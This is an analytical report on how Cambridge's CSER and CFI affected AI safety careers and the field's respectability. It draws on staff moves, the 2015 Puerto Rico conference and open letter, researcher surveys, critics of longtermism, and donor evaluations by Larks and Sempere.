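Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, moved to the part of government most directly concerned with AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British government announced grants for research on systemic AI safety, which covers the ways AI could harm society at large. Avin was to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). CSER's *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme AI safety* gave deepfakes and cyberattacks as examples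 of the risks, and said the research should also help people benefit from AI, for instance through higher productivity. The most promising proposals could become long-term projects with more money.

Avin had more direct influence choosing research projects than he would have had writing a submission to a committee. He was also unusually well prepared for the job. His Cambridge doctoral thesis, according to CRASSH, was about how governments should divide public money between scientific projects, and he had then spent years at CSER working on risks from AI. The appointment shows that the Institute valued his experience. To judge its effect on safety, we would need to know which projects he chose that someone else would have rejected, and what came of them.

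CSER lent him to the government on secondment, and he kept his post. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed him as an assistant research professor at CSER in May 2026.

Whittlestone moved from research into full-time policy work. Leverhulme CFI's *AI: Futures and responsibility* dates her senior research fellowship from 2018 to 2021. She was also deputy director of AI:FAR before she became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to *Jess Whittlestone*, an undated profile by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The profile features two papers she co-wrote in 2023, on regulating the most advanced AI models and on testing models for extreme risks. Both continue the case for monitoring AI that she had made at Cambridge. CFI and CSER therefore seem to have given her time to develop ideas she later used elsewhere, although she might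 have developed them in another job.

Shevlin is the clearest case of a move to an AI company. In April 2026, the student newspaper Varsity reported in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* that he would work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. Machine consciousness mainly concerns how people should treat machines, not whether machines will harm people. Readiness for artificial general intelligence could include a good deal of safety work, but how much is unclear from that description alone.

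The appointment also left Cambridge with less of Shevlin's time, though he kept a part-time role in teaching and research. He had come to the University in 2017, led CFI's educational programme and co-directed its Kinds of Intelligence programme. Companies can hire experienced people faster than a university can train them, and a centre that supplies staff to industry may have fewer people left to examine industry from outside.

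### How a post could help

In the 2010s, few universities offered jobs studying risks from advanced AI, but the centres' grants created some. In 2020, for example, Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo hired Burden on a grant they had won to study kinds of artificial general intelligence and the risks of each. Burden had two Oxford degrees in computer science and was finishing a doctorate at York. The grant let him work full-time on AI safety, and he later became a co-director of AI:FAR.

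Most of these jobs depended on temporary grants. CSER recruited up to four researchers in 2020 with money that ran until August 2024. A researcher who left when such a contract ended did not necessarily leave for something better, and the centre may have lost people it wanted to keep. Departures are therefore a poor measure of success unless the reasons are known.

The centres also supervised younger researchers. Zoe Cremer, a visiting student from ETH Zurich, spent the academic year 2018–19 at CFI studying models of AI progress with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Marta Halina. That year she joined Kemp, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh in writing the AI governance proposal that the United Nations panel highlighted. Shivam Patel, an undergraduate at Nirma University in India, came to Cambridge to build a computer model of how companies and other organisations develop AI, supervised by Whittlestone and Avin.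 Neither would easily have found a supervisor interested in these topics in an ordinary university department.

Short stays led to different results for the four summer visitors of 2019. The visits by Jayanti and Ross Gruetzemacher had the closest connection with AI. Jayanti wrote a report with Avin on who is accountable for the actions of autonomous weapons, then obtained her position at Harvard. Gruetzemacher wrote one paper with Avin and another with Whittlestone, and helped develop the game that became Intelligence Rising. His visit led to the longest collaboration of the four, and he was still studying the game with Avin six years later. Nathaniel Cooke worked on Kemp's database about the rise and fall of societies, and Siebe Rozendal wrote about the main uncertainties in research on catastrophic risk.

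Staff could also meet officials more easily than most young academics can. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) mentions regular meetings with senior civil servants through the Centre for Science and Policy, and advice to the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Rumtin Sepasspour, a foreign policy adviser in the Australian prime minister's office, came to CSER for four months to help researchers turn their work into policy ideas. Avin presented the 2018 report on malicious use to the Cabinet Office six years before he went to the AI Safety Institute. These meetings probably made CSER's researchers more useful to government, but there is no evidence that any particular meeting led to a job.

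CSER also indirectly created a few posts outside the University. By spring 2019, the parliamentary group for future generations had hired Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon as coordinators. The jobs gave them paid experience of working with politicians when hardly anyone in Parliament specialised in extreme risks.

### Researchers who were already committed

Selection is the main difficulty in crediting the centres with these careers. People who cared about AI safety were more likely to apply to CSER or CFI, and the centres were more likely to hire applicants with relevant experience. Many of these researchers might have reached similar positions through Oxford, a think tank or an AI company.

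In CSER's *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*, Belfield traced his interest in extreme risks to Christmas 2003, when his parents gave him Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*. As a student at Oxford he read Nick Bostrom's papers. His first job was at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he contributed to a report on technological risks. He then worked for several Labour members of Parliament. In 2016 he helped write a report on existential risk for the Finnish government. He applied to CSER later that year, when it advertised for someone with experience of policy, fundraising and research.

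Belfield had all three kinds of experience before he arrived, so CSER cannot take credit for his interest in the subject or his introduction to politics. It did give him a long time to use that experience. *Haydn Belfield*, a University of Oxford profile, mentions more than 40 publications since January 2017 and advice to the British, American and Singaporean governments, and most of his work concerns the security implications of AI. He might have produced something similar at Oxford, where he already had contacts and later began a doctorate, but only if somebody there had paid him to do it. CSER's share of the credit is also harder to judge because Rees, one of its founders, had drawn him towards the subject nine years before CSER existed.

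Maas had also entered the field before he joined the staff. He and two others wrote a paper in the special issue on catastrophic risk that Currie edited in 2018, and CSER did not count it among the papers there by its own researchers. Natalie Jones, who also later became a research associate, had a paper on future generations in the same issue. Burden already listed AI safety among his interests when CSER hired him.

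Other recruits fit this pattern less well. Avin wrote his thesis on research funding and turned to AI after he joined CSER, so the job may have redirected his career. Kemp came from climate policy and economic consulting but soon contributed to work on AI governance. In October 2019, Belfield gave his CSER colleagues an introduction to effective altruism, which suggests that at least some of them did not already know the movement well. Such recruits probably owed more of their interest in extreme risks to Cambridge, but many of them worked on biology, food or volcanoes, where a change of career does little for AI safety.

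A list of successful alumni can mislead. For example, a hypothetical centre hires 20 people who already care about AI safety, and the job raises each person's chance of working in the field five years later from 60% to 75%. It also hires 20 people from other fields, and the job raises each person's chance from 5% to 30%.

| Recruits | In the field without the job | In the field with the job | Difference |
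|---|---|---|---|
| 20 already committed | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| 20 from other fields | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The committed recruits account for 15 of the centre's 21 successes but only 3 of the 8 that the centre caused. A donor who looked only at the 21 would overestimate the centre's effect and might advise it to hire more committed recruits, the group it helped least.

The centres could estimate how much their jobs changed researchers' careers by comparing the people they hired with the runners-up for the same jobs. Runners-up wanted to do the same work and were nearly as well qualified, so any large gap between the two groups' later careers would probably reflect the job. There are few posts, so one runner-up who went on to run an AI laboratory could distort the result. Even so, donors would learn much more from this comparison than from a list of former staff.

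The effect also depends partly on who would have filled each job instead. If CSER had not hired Belfield, it would probably have hired another applicant, who would have had the salary and the contacts. Google DeepMind might have found another philosopher if Shevlin had declined. His effect on the company's work is the difference between what he does there and what that philosopher would have done.

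### Degree programmes and student groups

Teaching could reach many more people than research posts do. By early 2023, CFI offered a part-time Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society, which suits people who already have jobs, and a full-time MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. It was also advertising for a half-time associate teaching professor, initially for three years, to run both degrees and develop a planned doctorate and short courses, possibly including training for executives.

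The first students on CSER's own degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, began in 2025. Charlotte Hammer is an assistant professor in the same subject, specialising in health security, so the teaching covers dangers well beyond AI. A Cambridge MPhil usually takes about a year, so the first graduates have had little time to establish careers.

The size of these programmes is unknown, as is the number of graduates who have gone into AI safety. Enrolment figures alone would not show how much the degrees contribute to the field, because they cover broader subjects than safety.

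Selection affects students as well. Someone who pays for a master's degree in AI ethics has probably already decided to work in that area, and a part-time student may return to the same employer with the same job title. To estimate what the course changed, Cambridge would have to ask students about their plans and duties at the start and again a few years after they finished. Graduates who had moved into safety work could say whether the teaching, the qualification or the people they met had led to the move.

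CSER also supported Engineering Safe AI, a reading group run by Cambridge students. It introduced master's and doctoral students to AI safety research so that they would consider careers in it. The group focused more on technical safety than the degrees did, and it cost very little. Its members were already training in technical subjects, so even a few who moved into AI safety could have brought skills that philosophers and policy researchers usually lack. It is also unknown how many members changed their plans because of the group.

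## Evidence on reputation: did Cambridge make these concerns respectable?

In 2012, working on the dangers of AI could easily damage an academic's standing, and CSER's founders hoped that Cambridge's name would reduce that risk. Cambridge probably helped somewhat between 2012 and 2015, mostly by bringing eminent scientists to the subject, but Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and rapid progress in AI explain more of the change in attitudes.

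### The reputation trap

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalled a conversation with Martin Rees in the spring of 2012, when they were planning CSER. Price remarked that people regarded some of the issues they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this made the project important, because serious risks might be getting too little attention as a result. They decided that CSER could act as a "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and of their supporters to make neglected issues more respectable, and so help to find out which ones deserved attention and which could safely be ignored.

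Price calls the underlying problem a reputation trap. It works like this:

1. An early claim fails or sounds absurd, and most scientists come to see the whole subject as disreputable.
2. Anyone who takes the subject seriously risks the same reputation, so most researchers avoid it.
3. The few who remain find that colleagues dismiss their evidence without looking at it.
4. Hardly anyone with a good reputation checks the evidence, so the subject stays disreputable whether or not it deserves to.

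His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced signs of nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, at near room temperature. They had loaded palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Most groups that tried to repeat the result failed, and within months the claim was disreputable as well as unconvincing, as Messinger, Metzler and Price recounted in *Gatekeeping* (2026). Price argued that a failure to repeat an experiment justifies rejecting a claim only provisionally. The physicists he asked thought cold fusion very unlikely but not impossible, so he thought they should at least look at later results.

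His argument depends on the cost of mistakes, an idea he took from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a wasted test. Price's slogan for this is "High stakes/low bar". In rough terms, a warning is worth studying if:

*chance that it is right × harm that early study would prevent > cost of the study*

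For example, a £1 million study that could prevent £1 billion of harm is worthwhile if the warning has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being right. But nobody knows that chance, and a bad reputation is sometimes good evidence that it is tiny. In *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne replied to Price that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays that cold fusion ought to produce.

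Price also bet on the claims of two developers of cold fusion reactors, and lost in 2019. The three physicists who judged the bets agreed that neither developer had shown that the effect was more likely than not to be real, though they were more open to the idea that the field deserved study. A team funded by Google had looked for excess heat and found none. Price still expected the field to become mainstream. His experience suggests that people can overcorrect for a subject's bad reputation.

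Claims about AI risk were harder to check than claims about cold fusion, because a laboratory can repeat an experiment with palladium, but in 2012 nobody could test a prediction about machines that did not exist. Scientists had to rely more on how plausible the idea sounded and who believed it, so a famous university's support could make more difference.

Bostrom, at Oxford, described the same problem in *Apocalypse Soon* (The New Republic, 2014). He said that serious researchers might stay away for fear of being "associated with crackpots", and that a less prestigious university might have hesitated to fund his work. This supports Price's theory but weakens Cambridge's claim to credit, because Oxford had supported the subject since Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, seven years before CSER's launch.

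### The advisers

CSER had well-known advisers as well as Cambridge's name. By the summer of 2013, its advisory board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Elon Musk, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, had joined by January 2015. A doctoral student whose supervisor thought AI risk was science fiction could now point to the eminent scientists on CSER's board.

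Most of these people did not work on AI, and Hawking's achievements in physics gave him no special knowledge of it. Boden and Shanahan did work on AI, and Boden was a sceptic. Price told the Templeton World Charity Foundation in about 2017 that Boden thought artificial general intelligence unlikely in this century or the next. Her support may have done more than Hawking's to make these concerns respectable, because it showed that a researcher could take the subject seriously without expecting such machines soon.

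### Press coverage from 2012 to 2014

When the University announced CSER in November 2012, Cambridge's name brought plenty of attention but also a good deal of mockery, partly because of the contrast between an old university and film robots. The BBC illustrated *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* with a picture from *The Terminator*. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the centre would "(believe it or not)" study the risk of a robot takeover. An Oxford blog post, Practical Ethics' *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, collected other headlines, including one about a "Terminator centre".

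Not all the coverage was mocking. Business Insider Australia printed Price's comparison with gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people hate them. Even the BBC reported the scientists' view that dismissing the risk would be dangerous. But such coverage is poor evidence that the launch made the subject respectable.

By 2014 some journalists had become more serious. The New Republic's reporter explained at length why a machine might pursue a simple goal in a harmful way. But the article was mainly about Oxford and the launch of *Superintelligence*, and it treated CSER as the second British centre of its kind. A few articles can't establish a trend. A proper test would count mocking and serious articles in each year.

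The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on alignment, dated the change later than CSER's launch. MIRI wrote in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that in July 2014 long-term questions about AI were not part of mainstream discussion, and fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on alignment. A year later, Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were citing Bostrom's book. MIRI wanted to show donors that its subject was growing quickly, so it may have exaggerated the change. If its dates are roughly right, twenty months of publicity from Cambridge had not brought these questions into mainstream discussion by July 2014.

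### The Puerto Rico conference

CSER's clearest contribution came at the start of 2015. About 80 people, including the founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from universities and Google, met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January to discuss the future of AI. The organisers allowed no journalists, and participants agreed not to repeat each other's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore say that advanced AI might be dangerous without being quoted in the press.

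The programme also put the least respectable question among more ordinary ones. Participants began with the effects of AI on jobs and the economy, then discussed when machines might match human abilities. They then turned to a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about the idea that an AI might improve itself faster and faster, with Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn among the speakers. The conference ended with law and ethics.

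Accounts of who organised the conference differ:

- The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits Tallinn, FLI itself and CSER with funding and organisational support. Nobody from CSER's staff was among the eleven members of the scientific committee or the seven local organisers.
- CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, from CSER's host at Cambridge, names FLI and CSER as joint organisers and Tallinn as the funder. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that CSER had co-organised the conference.
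- GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* names only FLI as the organiser.
- The Future of Humanity Institute claimed a role in the organising and in writing the technical agenda, in collaboration with FLI.

FLI seems to have led the work, with help from CSER and money from Tallinn, who co-founded both. The committee's standing probably reassured AI researchers more than Cambridge's did. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had written the standard textbook on AI, and the three founders of DeepMind ran one of the most admired laboratories in the field. Of the advisers CSER named when it announced the letter that followed, only Shanahan was on the committee.

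### The open letter

That letter appeared on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, including all three CSER founders, Hawking, Musk and the president of the main American association for AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh later said that thousands of research leaders had signed. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets that had covered it, including the BBC.

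The signatories agreed to a modest statement. It called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", but did not mention extinction. The letter came with a list of research priorities in law, ethics, economics and computer science. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) pointed out that the intelligence explosion appeared only at the end of that list, and with some scepticism. CRASSH's account of the letter put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away.

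A signature therefore showed that a scientist thought safety research was worthwhile, not that they feared for humanity. The modest wording was probably necessary. An engineer who wanted more reliable self-driving cars could sign alongside someone who feared superintelligence, and both could then describe their work as AI safety. This made the subject more respectable, though partly by widening what the term covered.

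By August, FLI had chosen 37 research teams to receive $7 million in total from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Grants can change a subject's standing more than a letter does, because universities reward people who win them. In its *2015 in review* (2016), MIRI credited the growth of interest to Bostrom's book and to the conference, which it described as FLI's.

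The change was still incomplete two years later. In 2017 CSER held a workshop at Trinity College on risk and the culture of science, and invited researchers it called "mavericks" from nanotechnology risk, geoengineering, cold fusion and AI risk to describe how colleagues had treated them. Ó hÉigeartaigh said around the same time that CSER's sessions at the main machine-learning conferences had been very well received, so the response to work on AI risk may have depended on the audience.

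### Centres at other universities

Other universities might have copied Cambridge, or asked CSER how to set up centres of their own. Stanford professors started an Existential Risks Initiative in 2019, and the University of Chicago later opened an Existential Risk Laboratory. Both came after CSER, but the timing does not show that CSER influenced either. Oxford's institute was an older model, and by then donors and students were interested in the subject for many other reasons.

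Advice would also be a smaller contribution than inspiration. People who ask how to start a centre have usually decided that they want one, so good advice might save them a year or help them avoid a mistake. To claim more, CSER would need founders to confirm that their universities had refused until Cambridge set an example.

### Rival explanations

Several other things happened while CSER was trying to change attitudes. In the autumn of 2012, weeks before CSER's launch, a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This began the current wave of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. In January 2015, CRASSH explained why leading researchers had become concerned. The first reason it gave was this kind of progress, which made distant effects suddenly seem pressing.

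Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Date | What one would expect if it mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's support | From November 2012 | Attitudes improve from 2013, and towards CSER's other neglected subjects as well as AI |
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | Interest rises from late 2014, and newcomers cite the book |
| Deep learning | From autumn 2012 | Interest rises with each advance, mainly in AI |
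| ChatGPT and warnings from senior researchers | November 2022 to May 2023 | Attitudes change sharply in 2023 |

The arrival of Musk, Gates and Altman fits the second pattern best. For the later years, surveys of AI researchers provide some evidence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in California, and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and how likely human-level AI was to have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

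| Survey | Replies | Wanted more priority for safety research | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% |

Support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and hardly changed the year after. ChatGPT therefore can't explain the rise among researchers, though it had a large effect on politicians and the public. The median estimate of the danger stayed at 5%, which suggests that researchers became more willing to support the work without becoming more afraid. Price's theory would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that better AI systems had made safety a practical engineering problem. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited to each survey replied, and there was no comparable survey before CSER opened.

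Warnings from senior researchers mattered most in making talk of extinction respectable. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. That month he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. The statement made a much stronger claim than signatories of the 2015 letter had been asked to endorse. Hinton and Bengio had helped to invent the technology, so critics could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of it, as they could a philosopher or an astronomer.

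The best way to isolate Cambridge's effect would be to compare AI with another subject that CSER supported. CSER also lent its name to research on nanotechnology, which had no equivalent of deep learning or *Superintelligence*. To use invented numbers, if serious articles about the risks of AI rose from 10 a year to 60, while those about nanotechnology rose from 10 to 15, this would suggest that Cambridge's support added about five articles a year in each subject and that other causes added the remaining 45 in AI. This method would underestimate Cambridge's effect if CSER worked harder on AI than on nanotechnology. But interest in catastrophic risk from nanotechnology has had no revival comparable to AI's, which suggests that a university's support does little by itself.

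Concerns can also become respectable without winning agreement. In September 2026, Broad and Metz reported in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that many of the world's top researchers still thought the fears were wildly overblown. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, objected that the discussion was still framed as it had been before deep learning took off. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, traced that framing to effective altruists at Oxford, so even some critics of the idea assign Cambridge little responsibility for it.

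### What the critics say

In 2022 the economist Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to several hundred reviewers. Among those who saw only the name of its Nobel prize-winning author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only his little-known co-author's name. This supports the founders' belief that eminent names could get a neglected subject a hearing, but it also shows why critics worry about the method, since prestige can help a bad argument as easily as a good one.

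Suppose there are 100 neglected warnings, five of them sound, and a university's support raises each one's chance of serious study from 10% to 50%. On average, researchers will then study two more sound warnings and 38 more unsound ones. This may be a good result if the two sound warnings concern disasters and the researchers drop the other 38 when the evidence doesn't support them, but it is a bad one if they keep working on a subject because their jobs depend on it.

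Critics can also point out that some of the founders' numbers rested on little evidence. In his Templeton interview, Price put the existential risk from AI or synthetic biology this century at between zero and 10%. He called this a rough guess, based mostly on talking to people who knew more than he did. He was right to be cautious, but a newspaper reader might remember only that a Cambridge professor had said 10%.

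Other critics object to the ethics behind the field, longtermism, which holds that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority because so many people could live in it. Price drew on this reasoning when he explained that a disease that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 98%, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. A listener who didn't accept longtermism may still have thought "existential risk" was a neutral scientific term.

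Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer, a former visiting student at CFI, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kemp worked at CSER, so both were criticising their own field. They called its dominant approach "techno-utopian" and identified three assumptions behind it: that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have a duty to secure it, even by exceptional measures. Under these assumptions, a contented civilisation that lasted a million years with simple technology might count as a catastrophe.

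Cremer and Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group held these beliefs and should not decide for everyone which risks to run. They wanted scholars to study extinction separately from the techno-utopian ethics, and more of the public to take part in decisions about risk. They also feared that talk of saving all future people could justify dangerous emergency powers. The political scientists Christopher Hobson and Olaf Corry similarly warned in 2023 that governments might pursue their own interests in the name of humanity.

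Defenders of the field replied that nobody needs to be a techno-utopian to oppose extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive. Some also thought Cremer and Kemp had combined beliefs that people often hold separately. Others doubted that public deliberation would make the world safer, because voters can neglect future generations too. The first reply is a convincing defence of work on extinction, but it does not justify counting a low-technology future as a disaster.

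Cremer and Kemp also reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding. Some people who had read the drafts said they had objected to the quality of the arguments. If Cremer and Kemp were right, the field had developed a small reputation trap of its own, in which it was disreputable to criticize the field. CSER at least did not force Kemp out, and he was still there in 2023. His Cambridge post gave him, as a critic, some of the protection the founders had wanted for people who warned about AI.

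### How respectability changed the centres

Academia may have changed the centres more than they changed it. A researcher on a three-year contract soon needs another job, and university departments judge candidates by publications they recognise. A historian can review a paper on the fall of Rome, but in 2016 few departments had anyone who could judge a paper on controlling a superintelligent machine. Established subjects would therefore attract both authors and reviewers, even if nobody at CSER planned it.

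Price gave a more deliberate reason for breadth in his Templeton interview. He thought a sharp line between existential and merely catastrophic risks would cut across many academics' interests, and that a thriving research community needed to work on both. He also said AI worried him more than any other risk when he thought of his grandchildren, but most of the CSER papers sampled earlier were about catastrophe in general.

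CFI moved further in the same direction. The Leverhulme Trust's grant was a sign that the long-term future of AI had become an acceptable subject, but the Trust gave it to a centre that would study AI's benefits as well as its risks. A proposal devoted only to controlling superintelligent machines might well have failed in 2015.

The founders wanted a wide remit from the start, so academic pressure does not explain all of this breadth. To separate the two causes, one could compare the topics researchers proposed in their applications with the papers they later published. If people who arrived to work on AI control moved to subjects that were safer for their careers as their contracts neared their end, academic incentives would be the more likely cause.

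## Judgements of outside reviewers and repeat funders

Two outside reviewers who compared organisations for donors were lukewarm about CSER. Both thought it had some strong researchers, but that many of the others worked on subjects of little use to a donor worried about the long-term future. Several funders still supported the centre after its first years, but most of them had ties to Jaan Tallinn or to CSER's other early donors, so their grants are weak evidence that independent funders thought well of it.

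### How Larks compared the charities

The pseudonymous reviewer who questioned the rankings based on TERRA also published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations from 2016 to 2021. Larks, in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, likened the job to GiveWell's assessments of global health charities and, more loosely, to a securities analyst's work. The method was simple:

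1. Read the papers that each organisation produced in the past year, and judge what they added.
2. Compare this output with the organisation's budget, to get a rough idea of its average cost-effectiveness.
3. Consider how long its reserves would last, to see how urgently it needed money.
4. Donate accordingly.

In the first comparison, Larks also asked whether someone with no interest in safety would have written the same paper. Larks mostly ignored conferences and outreach, partly because papers are easier to judge and partly because Larks believed progress would come from persuading AI researchers. Larks thought good technical papers could do this, unlike political campaigning.

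The 2017 figures show how the second step could count against CSER. Larks put CSER's budget at about $750,000 and guessed that a bit less than half went on AI risk. He discussed three papers by its researchers, all on decision theory. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent about $117,000 that year, and Larks discussed six of its papers. If CSER spent $375,000 on AI, that is $125,000 per paper, compared with about $20,000 at the smaller institute.

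Larks did not calculate a cost per paper, and the figure is crude. It gives a short introduction to catastrophic risk the same weight as an original proof, and gives CSER's meetings with politicians no weight. Even so, CSER's papers would have had to be about six times as valuable to make up for the gap.

### The verdicts on CSER

The table gives the verdicts from five of the six comparisons, with the budget figures as Larks reported them:

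| Year | CSER's budget or spending | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not given | Too little published to recommend a donation | No research on its website |
| 2017 | About $750,000 | Less productive for its size than the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Few papers on AI |
| 2018 | About $1 million | More output, but on scattered subjects | An "eclectic" choice of topics |
| 2020 | £854,000 | No overall verdict | Mixed opinions of ten papers |
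| 2021 | $1.3 million | Many researchers not focused on the long-term future | Larks's own impression, and another reviewer's |

In 2016, Larks gave CSER much of the credit for the Leverhulme grant and called it good leverage, but wondered whether a second centre in the same city would have the same trouble hiring. CSER said it had several papers in peer review that it could not share yet. Larks found it disappointing that the centre had produced no public research in several years. The criticism was rather harsh, because CSER's first postdoctoral researchers had started only fifteen months earlier and academic papers often take longer than that to appear. Two years later, Larks accepted that timing might explain some of the earlier lack of output.

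In the 2017 comparison, Larks described the work of CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute as more mainstream than MIRI's. Larks considered MIRI's mathematical research a long shot that would be useful only if MIRI was right about how advanced AI would develop, but thought nobody else would do it. That year Larks donated mostly to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

Larks thought decision theory valuable for AI safety but was not persuaded by one of CSER's main arguments about it. Yang Liu and Huw Price had claimed that while people are deciding what to do, they have no degree of confidence about what they will do. Larks replied that someone forced to bet on their own decision would prefer one side of the bet at some odds, which suggests that they do have one. CSER's share of the credit for the other two papers was also unclear, since neither named the centre as a funder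 or affiliation.

By 2018, Larks's complaint was about focus. Shahar Avin had proposed awarding some research grants by lottery to give unusual ideas a better chance. Larks doubted that this would work and thought that reforming all of science funding was a very indirect way to prevent human extinction. Avin had also helped make a version of the computer game *Civilization V* in which players can develop superintelligence, and Larks thought the resulting press attention was less bad than expected. Larks was more positive about the special issue that Adrian Currie edited, and found it plausible that many of its papers would not have existed without CSER.

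Larks's opinions of individual papers remained mixed. In 2020, Larks liked the idea of the role-playing exercises that became Intelligence Rising but suspected that the designers had built some of the conclusions into the rules. The 2020 comparison also cited Riedel and Deibel's database, in which CSER ranked third in citations for strategy and governance research on AI safety from 2016 to 2020. FHI ranked first by a wide margin, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute second.

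In 2021, Larks gave the highest praise to a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield on whether cooperation between AI developers would break European competition law. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. Hua and Belfield found that such help could count as an illegal agreement between competitors, especially if it came late in a race between market leaders. Larks called the paper excellent, though its conclusion seemed more optimistic than its arguments. A safety promise is of little use if a company cannot lawfully keep it, so the paper fits the donor's standard well.

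### What the comparisons left out

Larks placed each joint paper under its first author's organisation. The 2018 report on malicious use therefore appeared under FHI, and the 2020 report on checking developers' claims under OpenAI, although CSER's researchers had helped lead both. Each comparison also listed the papers that an organisation's staff had contributed to elsewhere, but a reader who looked only at the discussion in CSER's section would have missed two of CSER's most important contributions to AI safety.

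The standard also counted against a centre that advised governments. Until at least 2018, Larks argued that pressing for regulation could turn AI researchers against safety, and that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. Larks was therefore unimpressed by much of the 2018 malicious-use report, which hardly dealt with extinction, and thought its main benefit was building credibility for later work. Someone who expected laws and government testing to matter would have given CSER more credit. By 2021 Larks favoured some policy work more, and praised the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for its skill in connecting researchers with the British government.

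Larks's personal connections are another reason to treat the verdicts with caution. Larks had been an intern at MIRI, had once applied for a job at FHI, and in 2017 had friends at most of the organisations under review, including CSER but not the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. By 2021 Larks had more conflicts, could not disclose all of them, and told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation. These disclosures do not show in which direction the connections might have biased the verdicts.

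At least one budget figure also seems to be wrong. Larks reported CSER's spending for 2019–20 as £854,000 in one comparison and gave the same number in dollars for 2020 in the next. At $1.28 to the pound, £854,000 is about $1.1 million, so reading pounds as dollars would understate CSER's spending by over a fifth. Such an error would not change the verdict, but it shows that comparisons of papers with budgets can be rough.

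The series ended with work published up to November 2021, so it does not cover CFI's general scales for language models, the review of company policies before the Bletchley summit, or Avin's move to the AI Safety Institute.

### Sempere's count of researchers

Nuño Sempere's main concern about CSER in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) was also its mixture of subjects. He wanted to see whether numerical estimates could help donors compare organisations that try to improve the long-term future. He did not manage to produce a ranking and warned readers not to base real decisions on the results, having found significant mistakes in two similar evaluations of his own.

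For CSER, Sempere skimmed the past research of everyone on the centre's website and sorted the people by their agreement with his priorities, which he called "alignment".

| Sempere's category | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | About 5 | 22% |
| Uncertain | About 4 | 17% |
| Unaligned or unproductive | About 14 | 61% |

Even if all four uncertain researchers were in the first group, it would contain only 39% of the total. Sempere thought CSER had a small group of strong researchers, but that too many of the others worked on things he did not expect to be valuable. The last category is hard to interpret because it combines people who worked hard on another subject, such as volcanoes, with people who achieved little.

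He acknowledged that the judgement was personal. He labelled the section "Unmitigated inside view", meaning that he had relied on his own opinion without adjusting for what others thought, and reported that commenters had called it "almost unfairly subjective". Before he looked into CSER, a colleague had told him that something was "weird" about it, which may have influenced what he found. He invited readers to repeat the count using their own values.

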